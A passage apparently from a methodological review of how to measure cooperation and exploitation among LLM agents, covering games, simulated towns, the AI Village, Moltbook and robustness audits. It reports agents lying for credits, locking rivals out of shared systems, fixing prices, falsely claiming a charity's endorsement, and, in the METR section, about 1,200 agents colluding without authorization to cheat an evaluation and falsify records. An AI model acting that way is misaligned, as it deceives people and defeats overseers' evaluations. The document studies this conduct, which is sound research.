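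Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors and fell from 37% to 10% in the one that charged for text. In the neutral condition, it rose from 38% to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant over ten runs (adjusted *p* = 0.117), but it was half as large as the rise under selection, so it would be a mistake to credit selection with the full gain. Rewriting probably contributed less in the market that fined errors, because that market replaced only 0.74 agents per round. The experiment did not involve cooperation, but a study of evolving cooperation needs the same neutral control.

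GPT-4o agents cooperated less over time in the donor game, but that decline is not a fixed property of the model either. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on networks, and cooperation persisted over 100 generations of copying and mutation. Its stability depended heavily on the network.

### Hundreds of strategies written as code

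Calling a language model for every move makes large populations expensive. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* avoids this by having each model describe a strategy in words and then translate it into a Python program. The program plays the game without further calls to the model, and people can read it before it is used. The models were prompted to be either selfish or collective, with four synonyms for each attitude. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, for a total of 9,216.

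Agents played a public goods game, a collective-risk game in which half the group had to contribute, and a common-pool resource game. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and agents saw only how many others had cooperated in previous rounds.

The researchers measured how each strategy behaves by running it against all 5,461 possible histories of its opponents' moves in a four-player, seven-round game. The table gives the average cooperation rate for collective strategies first, then for selfish ones.

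| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68%, 8% | 79%, 19% | 51%, 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39%, 14% | 70%, 22% | 33%, 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67%, 9% | 91%, 24% | 67%, 15% |

Three quarters of the histories (4,096) lead to a decision in the last round, when selfish strategies almost always defect. The averages therefore don't show much of what happens in earlier rounds. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last.

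The researchers next mixed each model's selfish and collective strategies in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and drew 200 random groups for each mixture. They measured welfare efficiency, which runs from 0% for the worst possible total welfare to 100% for the best. In the public goods game, welfare collapsed with Claude and GPT when the collective share fell to around 40%, but stayed fairly high with Gemini even in all-selfish groups. In the common-pool game, welfare with Gemini was high in groups of four whatever the mixture, but efficiency reached only 50% in all-collective groups of 64. In the collective-risk game, welfare was highest when about half the strategies were collective, because contributions above the threshold were wasted.

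Finally, the researchers simulated 512 users who could copy one another's model and attitude under the Fermi rule. Random mutations kept some variety in the population. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs.

| Outcome | Group size | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a collective attitude | 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
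| | 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare efficiency | 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| | 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Large groups drifted to low welfare in all three games. Their 23% in the collective-risk game is close to the 24% that a group of 64 scores when nobody contributes. That score is above zero because the worst outcome is for 31 agents to contribute and just miss the threshold of 32. Small groups did better partly because some consisted entirely of collective agents and earned enough for others to copy them.

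The rows differ in the return on contributing as well as in group size. The public goods multiplier was always 2, so a contributor got back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only 3% in a group of 64. This made the incentive to free-ride much stronger in the large groups. A multiplier of 32 in the groups of 64 would have kept the return at one half, but it would also have increased the gains from cooperation.

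Large groups still drifted to low welfare when the researchers varied the intensity of selection, but the size of the effect changed. With groups of 64 in the public goods game, welfare efficiency was 19% at an intensity of 0.25 and 1% at 4. In the common-pool game with groups of four, stronger selection cut the share of collective users from 61% to 12%, while welfare rose from 83% to 94%. Selection there favoured Gemini's selfish strategies, which used the resource sustainably in small groups, so a selfish instruction does not reliably lead to low welfare.

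The prompts told every agent to be selfish or collective, so the study shows what could happen under different mixtures of the two, but not how many agents would behave selfishly without such an instruction. A third set of strategies, written without any attitude word, would provide that unmodified baseline with little extra effort.

### Is the selection rule part of the baseline?

A selection rule determines which agents remain, and changing it can reverse the result. Huynh and colleagues cite an experiment by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts collapsed into defection when individuals competed but stayed prosocial when selection acted on groups. Even so, a selection rule appears to satisfy the conditions for an unmodified baseline, because it involves no retraining and need not add planted agents or a cooperation mechanism.

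Population size can have a similar effect. Huynh and colleagues used payoffs from their mixed groups to calculate which of the five models would spread under the Fermi rule. Within one group, whoever contributes less always earns more on average, since all members face the same risk. Selection therefore favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its partners, when the population was a single group of six. At a risk of 90%, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for models chosen at random. When 30 agents met in random groups of six, selection switched to Gemini at moderate and high risk, and a population of seven or eight was enough to cause the switch. Researchers need to report population size and group size separately, because a larger population helped here but larger groups did harm in the simulations with 512 users.

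*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a cooperative tendency persisted in populations of 12 agents under a Moran process, in which one agent at a time replaces another. The study does not show whether the selection rule or the population size explains why this result is more favourable than those from populations of hundreds of agents.

Whether selection belongs in the baseline depends on what the baseline is for. If a laboratory wants to know how a given set of agents behaves, the first generation is the baseline and selection is an intervention. If it wants to predict a market in which customers replace agents that earn too little, selection is part of the setting. The laboratory then has to justify its selection rule with evidence about how customers switch agents. The simulation with 512 users, for instance, leaves out brand loyalty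 and switching costs.

A laboratory can cover both cases by starting three sets of runs from the same first generation. The first set keeps all its agents, the second replaces agents at random, and the third replaces them at the same rate but according to payoff. The difference in results between payoff-based and random replacement is the effect of selection, and the difference between random replacement and none is the effect of rewriting and chance. The first generation should include some cooperation, because there is little variation to select from when nearly every agent defects from the start, as in Tewolde and colleagues' one-shot dilemmas.

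## Observing agents where no payoffs are defined

The measures described so far rely on payoffs that an experimenter defined. Agents that share a server, run a fundraiser or post on a forum have no payoff table, so a researcher has to decide from the record of what they did who cooperated and who exploited whom. Exploitation has the same definition as in games, but the researcher has to establish the gain, the trust and the loss separately.

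### Coding behaviour without a payoff table

Resource accounts are the closest substitute for payoffs. If the environment records who holds money, computing time or access rights, a researcher can compare each agent's holdings before and after an interaction. Researchers can also use accounts to detect lies. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns where agents needed credits to restore their energy. Some agents told their neighbours that they had no credits left and were about to shut down, when the ledger showed that they still had credits. If a neighbour gives the liar credits, the liar gains from its trust and the neighbour is poorer than if it had ignored the plea.

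Where no account exists, researchers can measure traces of joint work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports on groups of up to 80 agents that built a computer game together. One measure was the fraction of proposed code changes that made it into the shared version. Another, code sharing, captures how far an agent works on files that others also write. If *p* is the share of a file that the agent wrote itself, then, summing over files,

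code sharing = Σ *p*(1 − *p*) / Σ *p*

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18 for code sharing, while one that wrote 10% of each scores 0.9. Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. If we judged by acceptance rate alone, we would mistake this avoidance for cooperation. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with much code sharing.

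Most other behaviour needs a rater, human or model, who assigns it to a category. Raw agreement between two raters is misleading when the behaviour is rare, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters read 100 messages and each marks 10 as deceptive, but they have only 5 of those in common. They agree on 90 of the 100. Two raters who each marked 10 messages at random would agree on 82 on average, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. Even a high kappa doesn't prove the raters right, because two copies of one model may make the same mistakes. Where an account exists, it is a better check than agreement between raters.

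### Simulated towns

Emergence World shows how much the coding scheme matters. Akkil and colleagues, at the company Emergence AI, ran five towns of ten agents for 15 days with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Each of four towns ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Agents could talk, trade, vote on laws, punch, steal and set buildings on fire. The paper dates from May 2026, and news reports that November described the agents as left unsupervised.

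The researchers counted crimes from successful uses of the relevant tools. Separately, they used a model to flag violations of any kind, including deception, across all 70,489 logged actions, and checked each deception flag against the ledger and other logs. The table's crime totals for the Gemini, Grok and GPT-5-mini towns come from *Researchers Left AI Agents In A Simulation Without Supervision* (Yetman, 2026). The mixed town's total comes from a breakdown by agent that includes at least one threat as well as punches, thefts and arson.

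| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | All violations flagged | Deceptions flagged | Deceptions confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 29 | 29 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 1,018 | 16 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 414 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 600 | 28 | 12 |

The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. The model's totals are much higher than the crime counts partly because it also counted failed attempts and later mentions of the same act. Of its 81 deception flags, the researchers confirmed 39, rejected 14 (some were true complaints about thefts), and could not check 17. The other 11 came from experiments in which Claude agents knowingly spread false claims to see how the town would react. A lie told to five neighbours also counts as five, and the researchers estimate that the Claude town's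 29 flags represent about six episodes.

A confirmed lie is only attempted exploitation unless somebody acts on it. Akkil and colleagues checked whether vote-buying offers and bribes went through. Agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes, but only two such deals went through across all five towns, and no bribes did.

The labels for whole towns are less reliable. Under the written rules, a town has collapsed if fewer than half of its agents remain, which was true of both the GPT-5-mini town and the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues instead labelled the GPT-5-mini town "dysfunction without governance", a category that requires an intact population, and the mixed town a case of complex mixed dynamics. They applied the labels themselves and had not yet measured agreement with another rater.

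These towns are also doubtful as unmodified baselines. The prompt told agents that they could restore their "influence" by punching or intimidating others, though it also called violence criminal. The profile of one agent, Anchor, told it to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. *Guardrails Between Agents* rebuilt the town with a newer Grok model, and Anchor committed 152 of the 191 crimes in the five baseline runs of its second study. The total is not a finding, because the researchers had raised the rewards for crime until pilot runs produced at least ten crimes a day. In the first study, before that change, three baseline runs under identical rules had between 0 and 33 crimes. Nearly all the crime in that study was intimidation, which the original crime count leaves out, so its figures are not comparable with the original ones.

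Akkil and colleagues argue that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Kade, a Claude agent, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the Claude town but three in 4,122 actions in the mixed one, all against an agent that had burned down Kade's home. This difference could be chance, since at Kade's mixed-town rate we would expect only 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and none about a quarter of the time. The Grok agents' violation rate changed much more, falling from 4.6% among themselves to 0.4% in the mixed town. But none of the Grok agents in the mixed town had Anchor's profile, so some of the difference may come from their roles. *Guardrails Between Agents* counts only one run per model, but Akkil and colleagues report that they ran each town several times with the same broad outcome, though they publish figures for only one run of each.

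### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In Anthropic's most informative experiment, three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes of this open-ended situation per model.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's work and protected their own. Anthropic sorted the episodes by how the conflict ended:

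| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Force | An agent settles the conflict by shutting others out of the shared system |
| Passivity | All agents but one refuse to take part any further |
| Truce | All agents agree on a resolution, such as standing down |
| Unsettled | None of these happens within four hours |

With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 episodes ended in a truce. Each episode started fresh, so the results are independent, and the 95% confidence interval is about 94% to 99.5%. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

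These categories describe only how an episode ends. In some Mythos episodes, one agent shut the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Such an episode counts as a truce even though one side reached it by force. Recording the first use of force and the amount of work lost would show how much damage came before the agreement.

The categories also don't correspond neatly to cooperation and exploitation. Under passivity, the remaining agent gets its way because the others held back, which may be exploitation. A truce can favour one side too. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to decide which language would win. In one of them, the agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers gave up their own users' instructions. The losers lost little compared with endless conflict, but they may have lost a good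 deal compared with a fair contest.

At most one of the three agents could complete its task, so the experiment shows how agents behave when their instructions cannot all be satisfied. It does not measure how often agents commit sabotage when they merely work side by side. Running the same set-up with compatible tasks would measure that.

### A crowded queue and a pricing game

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

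This is a common-pool resource under extreme overuse, but we cannot calculate its efficiency from the two numbers alone. If the system could have handled only 120 jobs, the agents used nearly all its capacity and the waste was in the requests, but if it could have handled 10,000, they made it almost useless. Anthropic reports neither the capacity nor how the 117 jobs were distributed, so we cannot tell whether some agents crowded out others that had shown restraint.

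The pricing game has payoffs, but Anthropic reports what the agents wrote and how they set prices rather than what they earned. Three to eight agents sold goods with identical wholesale costs, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

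The agreements are direct evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with the same costs also end up at the same price when they compete fiercely. The profit index for price-fixing would help distinguish the two by showing how far the price is above cost. Copies of one model may also arrive at the same high price without an agreement, since they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. Buyers would pay too much whether or not the sellers had agreed on the high price, but banning communication would prevent only the agreements.

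Anthropic's account leaves out the full prompts and logs, so outsiders cannot recode the episodes, measure agreement between raters or check whether the instructions encouraged agents to persist regardless of the consequences. All the agents were Claude models, so the differences between versions may not carry over to other companies' models. Import AI (2026) describes a related observation from Google DeepMind, in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, the cheating spread, and other agents tried to counter it but lacked the tools to stop it. Conflict within a group of agents is evidently not unique to Claude, but the tasks are too different to compare rates.

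### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest, has run a group of agents for more than a year. The agents have their own computers, internet access and memory files, and they share a group chat. The project began with four agents for two hours a day and has grown to 27 agents for eight hours a day, usually with a shared goal that lasts one to three weeks. Kozobarich, who followed the agents as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, calls the project "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment.

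The AI Village has moved closer to a baseline over time. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that people took an active part in the chat while the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, so the 2025 record mixes cooperation among agents with help from people. The chat has since become agent-only. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) attributes a later fundraiser's lower total partly to the loss of human help and partly to the fading novelty of AI fundraisers. The organisers still set most of the goals, and an automatic reminder prompts idle agents to continue.

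Kozobarich's cases show why a researcher should not code behaviour from the agents' own accounts. During a project on global poverty, the agents offered nonprofits a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. Heifer International politely declined, but the agents recorded the reply as a sign of support. By the end of the campaign, they were falsely telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The agent that repeated this claim may have relied on a summary in its memory, so a coder who has only the final message cannot tell deception from error.

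In another case, the agents built a game in which some of them were secretly saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed its role in the chat and then denied it. Another agent presented the timestamped log, but others began to doubt the evidence, and the agent that first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A survey of the agents' beliefs would have recorded a consensus contradicted by the platform's log.

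### Agents that gave up their own task

*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Anderson, describes real incidents in which agents also coordinated without authorization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) examines one that began in an OpenAI security evaluation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks, and they looked together for ways to get a passing score anyway. Some ran what METR calls "self-risking experiments", which could ruin their own attempt but gave the others useful information.

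In November, i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) presented these cases as self-sacrifice. They count as cooperation, as the term is used for games, only if the agent gave something up, and often it gave up very little. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agents recruited for such experiments had already seen forbidden answers or were close to the end of their runs. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

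That estimate may have been wrong. The agents believed that the grader would disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer illegitimately, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented this check. An agent that helped therefore believed it was giving up almost nothing, although it could have passed by cheating. The data should record its help both as a small sacrifice, based on the agent's beliefs, and as a large one, based on the actual scoring rules.

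The same act can also count as exploitation. METR found that recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on agents to take part. If a recruiter persuades another agent to give up a real chance of success and benefits from the result, it has gained at the expense of an agent that trusted it. Because the group aimed to cheat the evaluation, all this cooperation was also collusion from OpenAI's point of view.

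According to i24NEWS, the sociologist Or Rubin suggests that the agents may have given in because training makes models agreeable, because they copied the self-sacrifice in human writing, or because they learned to put a group's success first. Anderson adds that OpenAI believes it made the agents more deferential by training them to work under another agent's direction. The transcripts alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

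These observations also cannot provide a baseline rate, because the agents that joined in were mostly those with impossible tasks and OpenAI had relaxed some safeguards for the evaluation. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to classify them, which it describes as often unreliable. Under a narrow definition, METR estimated that at least 20% of agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. Under a looser definition that included some other forms of tampering, the estimate was around 50%.

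### Who writes the posts on an agent-only platform?

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offers far more data than any of these projects. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. But people could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let them post directly under an agent's name. Posts written by people are not evidence of how agents behave, and an unmodified baseline also excludes agents steered by their owners, such as one told to promote a cryptocurrency.

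Li tried to use timing to separate autonomous activity from activity influenced by people. Most of the agents used software that activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas people can intervene at any time. Li measured how irregularly each agent posted using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. Among the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people.

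| Classification | Coefficient of variation | Share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Below 0.5 | 15.3% |
| Unclear | 0.5 to 1 | 29.9% |
| Influenced by people | Above 1 | 54.8% |

Moltbook became famous for six phenomena, such as agents claiming to be conscious or founding a religion, but none of them clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments, so a few operators would have heavily skewed a simple count of comments.

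The timing method is better at identifying automation than human influence. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of early Moltbook agents, accepts that regular posting shows automation but objects that irregular posting does not prove a human author, since agents may respond to mentions, choose not to post, or stop when the owner's laptop is off. The arithmetic supports this objection. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for 20 intervals and then goes offline for two days has a coefficient of variation of 1.5, so the method would count it as influenced by people. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts on a random half of those occasions would score about 0.7 and count as unclear.

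Li's main check on the classification used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, a much higher share than among agents overall. This suggests that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but an attentive owner can restart an agent without writing its posts. Two other possible signs of human influence, promotional or similar content and the characteristics of the owner's Twitter account, were unrelated to timing, so neither confirms the classification. Li interprets them as separate dimensions of influence.

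Even perfect detection of human authors would not settle whether the agents were unmodified. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, making it more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. A perfectly regular agent may therefore be following its owner's detailed instructions. Studies that skip these checks can still describe the text on the platform. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), for example, does not verify that the accounts are non-human and limits its conclusions to text that looks agent-like. To establish a baseline, a laboratory needs either accounts whose instructions it knows and whose owners do not intervene, or a closed platform such as the one where Alisch and colleagues ran the same world ten times.

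### What observation and games can each show

Observation reveals actions that nobody thought to include in a game, such as holding a contest with slanted criteria or presenting a charity's rejection as an endorsement. It also shows who outside the group is affected, including the users whose instructions the losing agents abandoned.

We rarely know how many opportunities lie behind the observed cases, however. We know that some agents gave up their own task, but to calculate a rate we would also need to know how many were asked to and refused. In a game, the experimenter knows every opportunity and every benchmark, and can change one payoff to see whether behaviour changes. But the agents choose from a short list of actions, often in a situation they recognise. Anthropic's conflict over programming languages falls between the two, since agents could act freely but began from a fixed starting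 point, and the scenario was repeated 120 times.

Researchers could study METR's cases the same way in a laboratory. They would give agents harmless tasks with a known chance of success, from 0% to 100%, and have another agent ask them to abandon their attempt so that a group could succeed. If agents agree only when their own chance is close to zero, the agents in METR's transcripts probably gave up little to help their groups. If the tested agents also agree when their chance is 75%, and do so more often when the other agent insists, they are easy to exploit.

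## Sensitivity to wording, model choice and memorised experiments

Even in a carefully designed game, the result may depend on details that seem irrelevant, such as which of two actions the prompt lists first. Models may also repeat the outcome of the original experiment because their training data described it. In either case, the cooperation rate can be consistent across runs and still be a poor measure of how the agents respond to the incentives.

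### Two kinds of change

A representation-level change presents the same information differently, for example by writing a persona as a table instead of a sentence. A design-level change alters what the agents know or how the setting works, for example by giving them a selfish persona or cutting their memory from five rounds to two. Agents may have good reason to behave differently after a design-level change, but not after a representation-level change, because the game is the same.

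Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, measured how large the second kind of shift can be. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Both had the persona of a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff and looks for exploitable patterns. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less with the list than with the paragraph. The gap was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

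The follow-up by Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, reports GPT-5.2 cooperation of 98.2% with the paragraph persona and 23.0% with the list persona, a gap of 75.2 points. The printed personas differ slightly in wording as well as layout. The paragraph's instruction is to gain an advantage "while staying competitive", whereas the list has a separate item, "Stay strategic and competitive". The table has the same four phrases as the list, so comparing those two helps separate the effect of layout from that of wording.

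| Model | List instead of paragraph | Table instead of paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 points | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The new wording alone cannot explain GPT-5.2's drop in cooperation, because the same phrases in a table left its cooperation almost unchanged. The wording might explain Gemini's drop, since the list and the table lowered its cooperation equally.

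Games against scripted opponents did not show how GPT-5.2 agents would treat each other. GPT-5.2 cooperated less against all four scripts with the table persona than with either of the other layouts. Against a script that always cooperates, it earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the paragraph, which is possible only if it defected in every round with the table and never with the paragraph. But two agents with the table persona cooperated in about 97% of their decisions when playing each other. Ye and colleagues attribute such differences to interaction between the agents. Interaction cannot explain the first round, when neither player has seen a move, and agents that defected in the first of ten rounds could not have reached 97%. The prompts in the two settings probably differed too. One possible difference is the name for the other player, which is "opponent" in the printed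 history templates but "other agent" when two models play each other.

### The TRAILS audit

Ye and colleagues conclude that a claim should be no stronger than the tests behind it. Their checklist, TRAILS, covers eight design-level areas that researchers could vary, from the choice of model to the size of the population, and five representation-level ones, including formatting, the order of instructions and the way the prompt presents past rounds. How much of the checklist a study should cover depends on its claim. The table gives examples of their three levels for a public goods game.

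| Type of claim | Example | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Some agents stop contributing | More than one prompt, random seed and model |
| Mechanism | Agents stop contributing because they see others free-ride | Also personas, memory, rules of interaction, environment and measures |
| Policy | Publishing contributions would keep agents cooperating in a real market | The broadest set, because people may act on the result |

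Open-ended simulations and high-stakes subjects also call for more tests.

Before looking at the results, researchers should state what would count as preserving the claim. They should also decide whether each change corresponds to something meaningful in the situation they are modelling. The layout of a persona doesn't correspond to anything meaningful, so Ye and colleagues label the claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably "implementation-sensitive". In their other experiment, 100 agents discussed AI regulation on a simulated social network. The share of interactions between agents with similar views rose from 46% to 54% when the starting network linked more like-minded agents. Real networks differ in this way, so the claim that an echo chamber forms is "scope-limited", meaning it holds for some networks and not others.

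Auditing adds work, but Ye and colleagues argue that exploratory studies need only a light audit and that researchers can concentrate on the changes most likely to undermine their claim. The workload is modest for the four-agent public goods game declared earlier. Running a baseline and five rewordings 30 times each in three models takes 540 runs and 21,600 decisions.

Audits also need to be repeated. In the first paper's social network, showing GPT-5.2 agents ten posts instead of five made them interact more with like-minded agents, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, the effect of more frequent activity was significant and the effect of extra posts was not. The first paper's *p*-values were not corrected for the number of tests, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because the estimated effect of the extra posts on one measure also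 fell, from 0.030 to 0.001.

### SILICA's five environments

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) describes a much broader audit, using a system called SILICA. It covers twelve open-weight models in five environments, with 9,115 runs on a single consumer graphics card. The results in each environment can be compared with a published result from experiments with people.

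| Environment | Result with people | Models that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | 20–50% cooperation | 0 of 12 |
| Public goods, four agents, ten rounds | About 50% of the endowment in round 1 | 8 of 11 |
| | About 15% in round 10 | 0 of 11 |
| Bargaining: offer in the ultimatum game | 40% of the total | 1 of 12 |
| Bargaining: gift in the dictator game | 28% of the endowment | 0 of 12 |
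| 11–20 game | 17 is the most common request | Measured as a distance |
| Naming game, 24 agents | A shared name always emerges | 10 of 12, in most runs |

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the other player rejects it, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give the other. The bargaining environment also includes a trust game. In the 11–20 game, two players each request between 11 and 20 points and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one point less than the other receives 20 more.

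The models tended to behave like people at first and then diverge. People contribute less to a public good as the rounds go on, but seven of the eleven models contributed more in the last round than in the first, three contributed the same and one contributed less. Costly punishment raises contributions among people, but adding it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment.

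Bin Tareaf's robustness tests changed one factor at a time. In the repeated games, each change had ten runs per model and the baseline had 30. The one-shot games had too few runs for significance tests. Design-level changes had a significant effect in 56 of 111 comparisons (50%) and representation-level changes in 8 of 71 (11%).

Some of those eight effects were very large. Listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points, from a baseline of 85%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. Putting the persona in a table reduced the share of runs in which Phi-3 agents agreed on a name from 90% to zero. Among the design-level changes, asking the agents to reason step by step, which many researchers would consider a neutral choice, lowered Qwen3-8B's cooperation by 99 points.

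The two percentages probably overstate how often each kind of change has an effect, because Bin Tareaf left out comparisons in which every run gave the same value. They also depend on how changes are classified. One change renamed the actions in moral terms, as acting fairly or exploiting. Bin Tareaf counts this as design-level because the labels add a judgement, while Ye and colleagues count a similar change as representation-level because the payoffs stay the same. Bin Tareaf's choice seems better, since an agent may reasonably respond to a hint that one action is wrong.

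### Testing whether two results are the same

The other 63 representation-level comparisons do not show that the change made no difference, because a test with few runs can miss a real effect. To show that two results are close enough, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, called the margin, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the actual difference. The results count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

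SILICA uses these tests to compare models with people. In the public goods game, people contribute about 0.50 of their endowment in round 1, and the margin is 0.10. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.55 over 30 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error is 0.10/√30, or about 0.018, so the 90% interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.08. The whole interval lies within the margin, so Llama passes. An ordinary test on the same numbers would show a significant difference (*p* is about 0.01), because Llama differs from people, but by less than the margin. The choice of margin can also decide the result. Qwen2.5-7B passed with an average of 0.40, which is right at the edge of the margin.

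A baseline of AI agents need not resemble people, but the same test can show that a rewording is harmless. Suppose a laboratory accepts a difference of up to 5 percentage points, and cooperation rates have a standard deviation of 10 points between runs. With ten runs per wording, the confidence interval extends almost 8 points on either side of the observed difference, so the test cannot succeed even if the observed averages are identical. With 30 runs per wording, it extends 4.3 points, and the test succeeds only if the observed averages are within 0.7 points of each other. Showing that a rewording is harmless therefore usually takes more runs than detecting an effect.

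### SILICA's ladder of claims

Bin Tareaf grades claims on three levels:

- Tier 1, exploratory: the result appears in the baseline of at least one model.
- Tier 2, robust: the effect also keeps its direction in at least 80% of conditions in at least three model families, and altered payoffs do not reverse it.
- Tier 3, transferable: the result also passes the equivalence test against people, and the transcripts fit the mechanism found in the human experiment.

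No result reached Tier 3, and only the formation of shared names reached Tier 2. The three model families were Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. Alibaba developed the first two, and counting them as one family would drop the shared-names result to Tier 1.

The rule on altered payoffs is also odd in this case. In SILICA's altered naming game, agents earn points for choosing different names. Agents that keep agreeing help the claim reach Tier 2, even though they are ignoring their incentives. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited the margins and main outcomes about three hours before the first run, but that plan did not include the ladder. Tier 3 is also the wrong target for a study of AI agents as such. A better top level would require the result to hold in the models that companies deploy.

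### From small open models to frontier models

Bin Tareaf states that the results do not establish how frontier models behave. All twelve models fit on one graphics card. Only one, a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, was trained for reasoning, and the Qwen3 models ran with their reasoning mode off.

SILICA's own results also show no consistent trend to support extrapolation. As Qwen3 models grew from 4 to 32 billion parameters, their choices in the 11–20 game came steadily closer to people's, but their final contributions to the public good fell from 100% to zero. Qwen2.5's final contributions rose from 48% to 79% between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Newer versions can also behave quite differently from older ones. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of prisoner's dilemma decisions, while Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in all of them.

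The experiments by Ye and colleagues are the better guide to larger models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted even more strongly to a persona's layout than Qwen3-14B did to the order of two actions, so larger models can be sensitive to presentation too. Newer versions have since replaced these models as well, and DeepSeek's small response shows that the effect varies between developers. So neither SILICA's 11% nor the 76 points is a reliable estimate for a new model. A laboratory can still repeat the tests that produced large effects, such as reversing the order of the actions, on the model it uses.

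### Could the agents be repeating what they have read?

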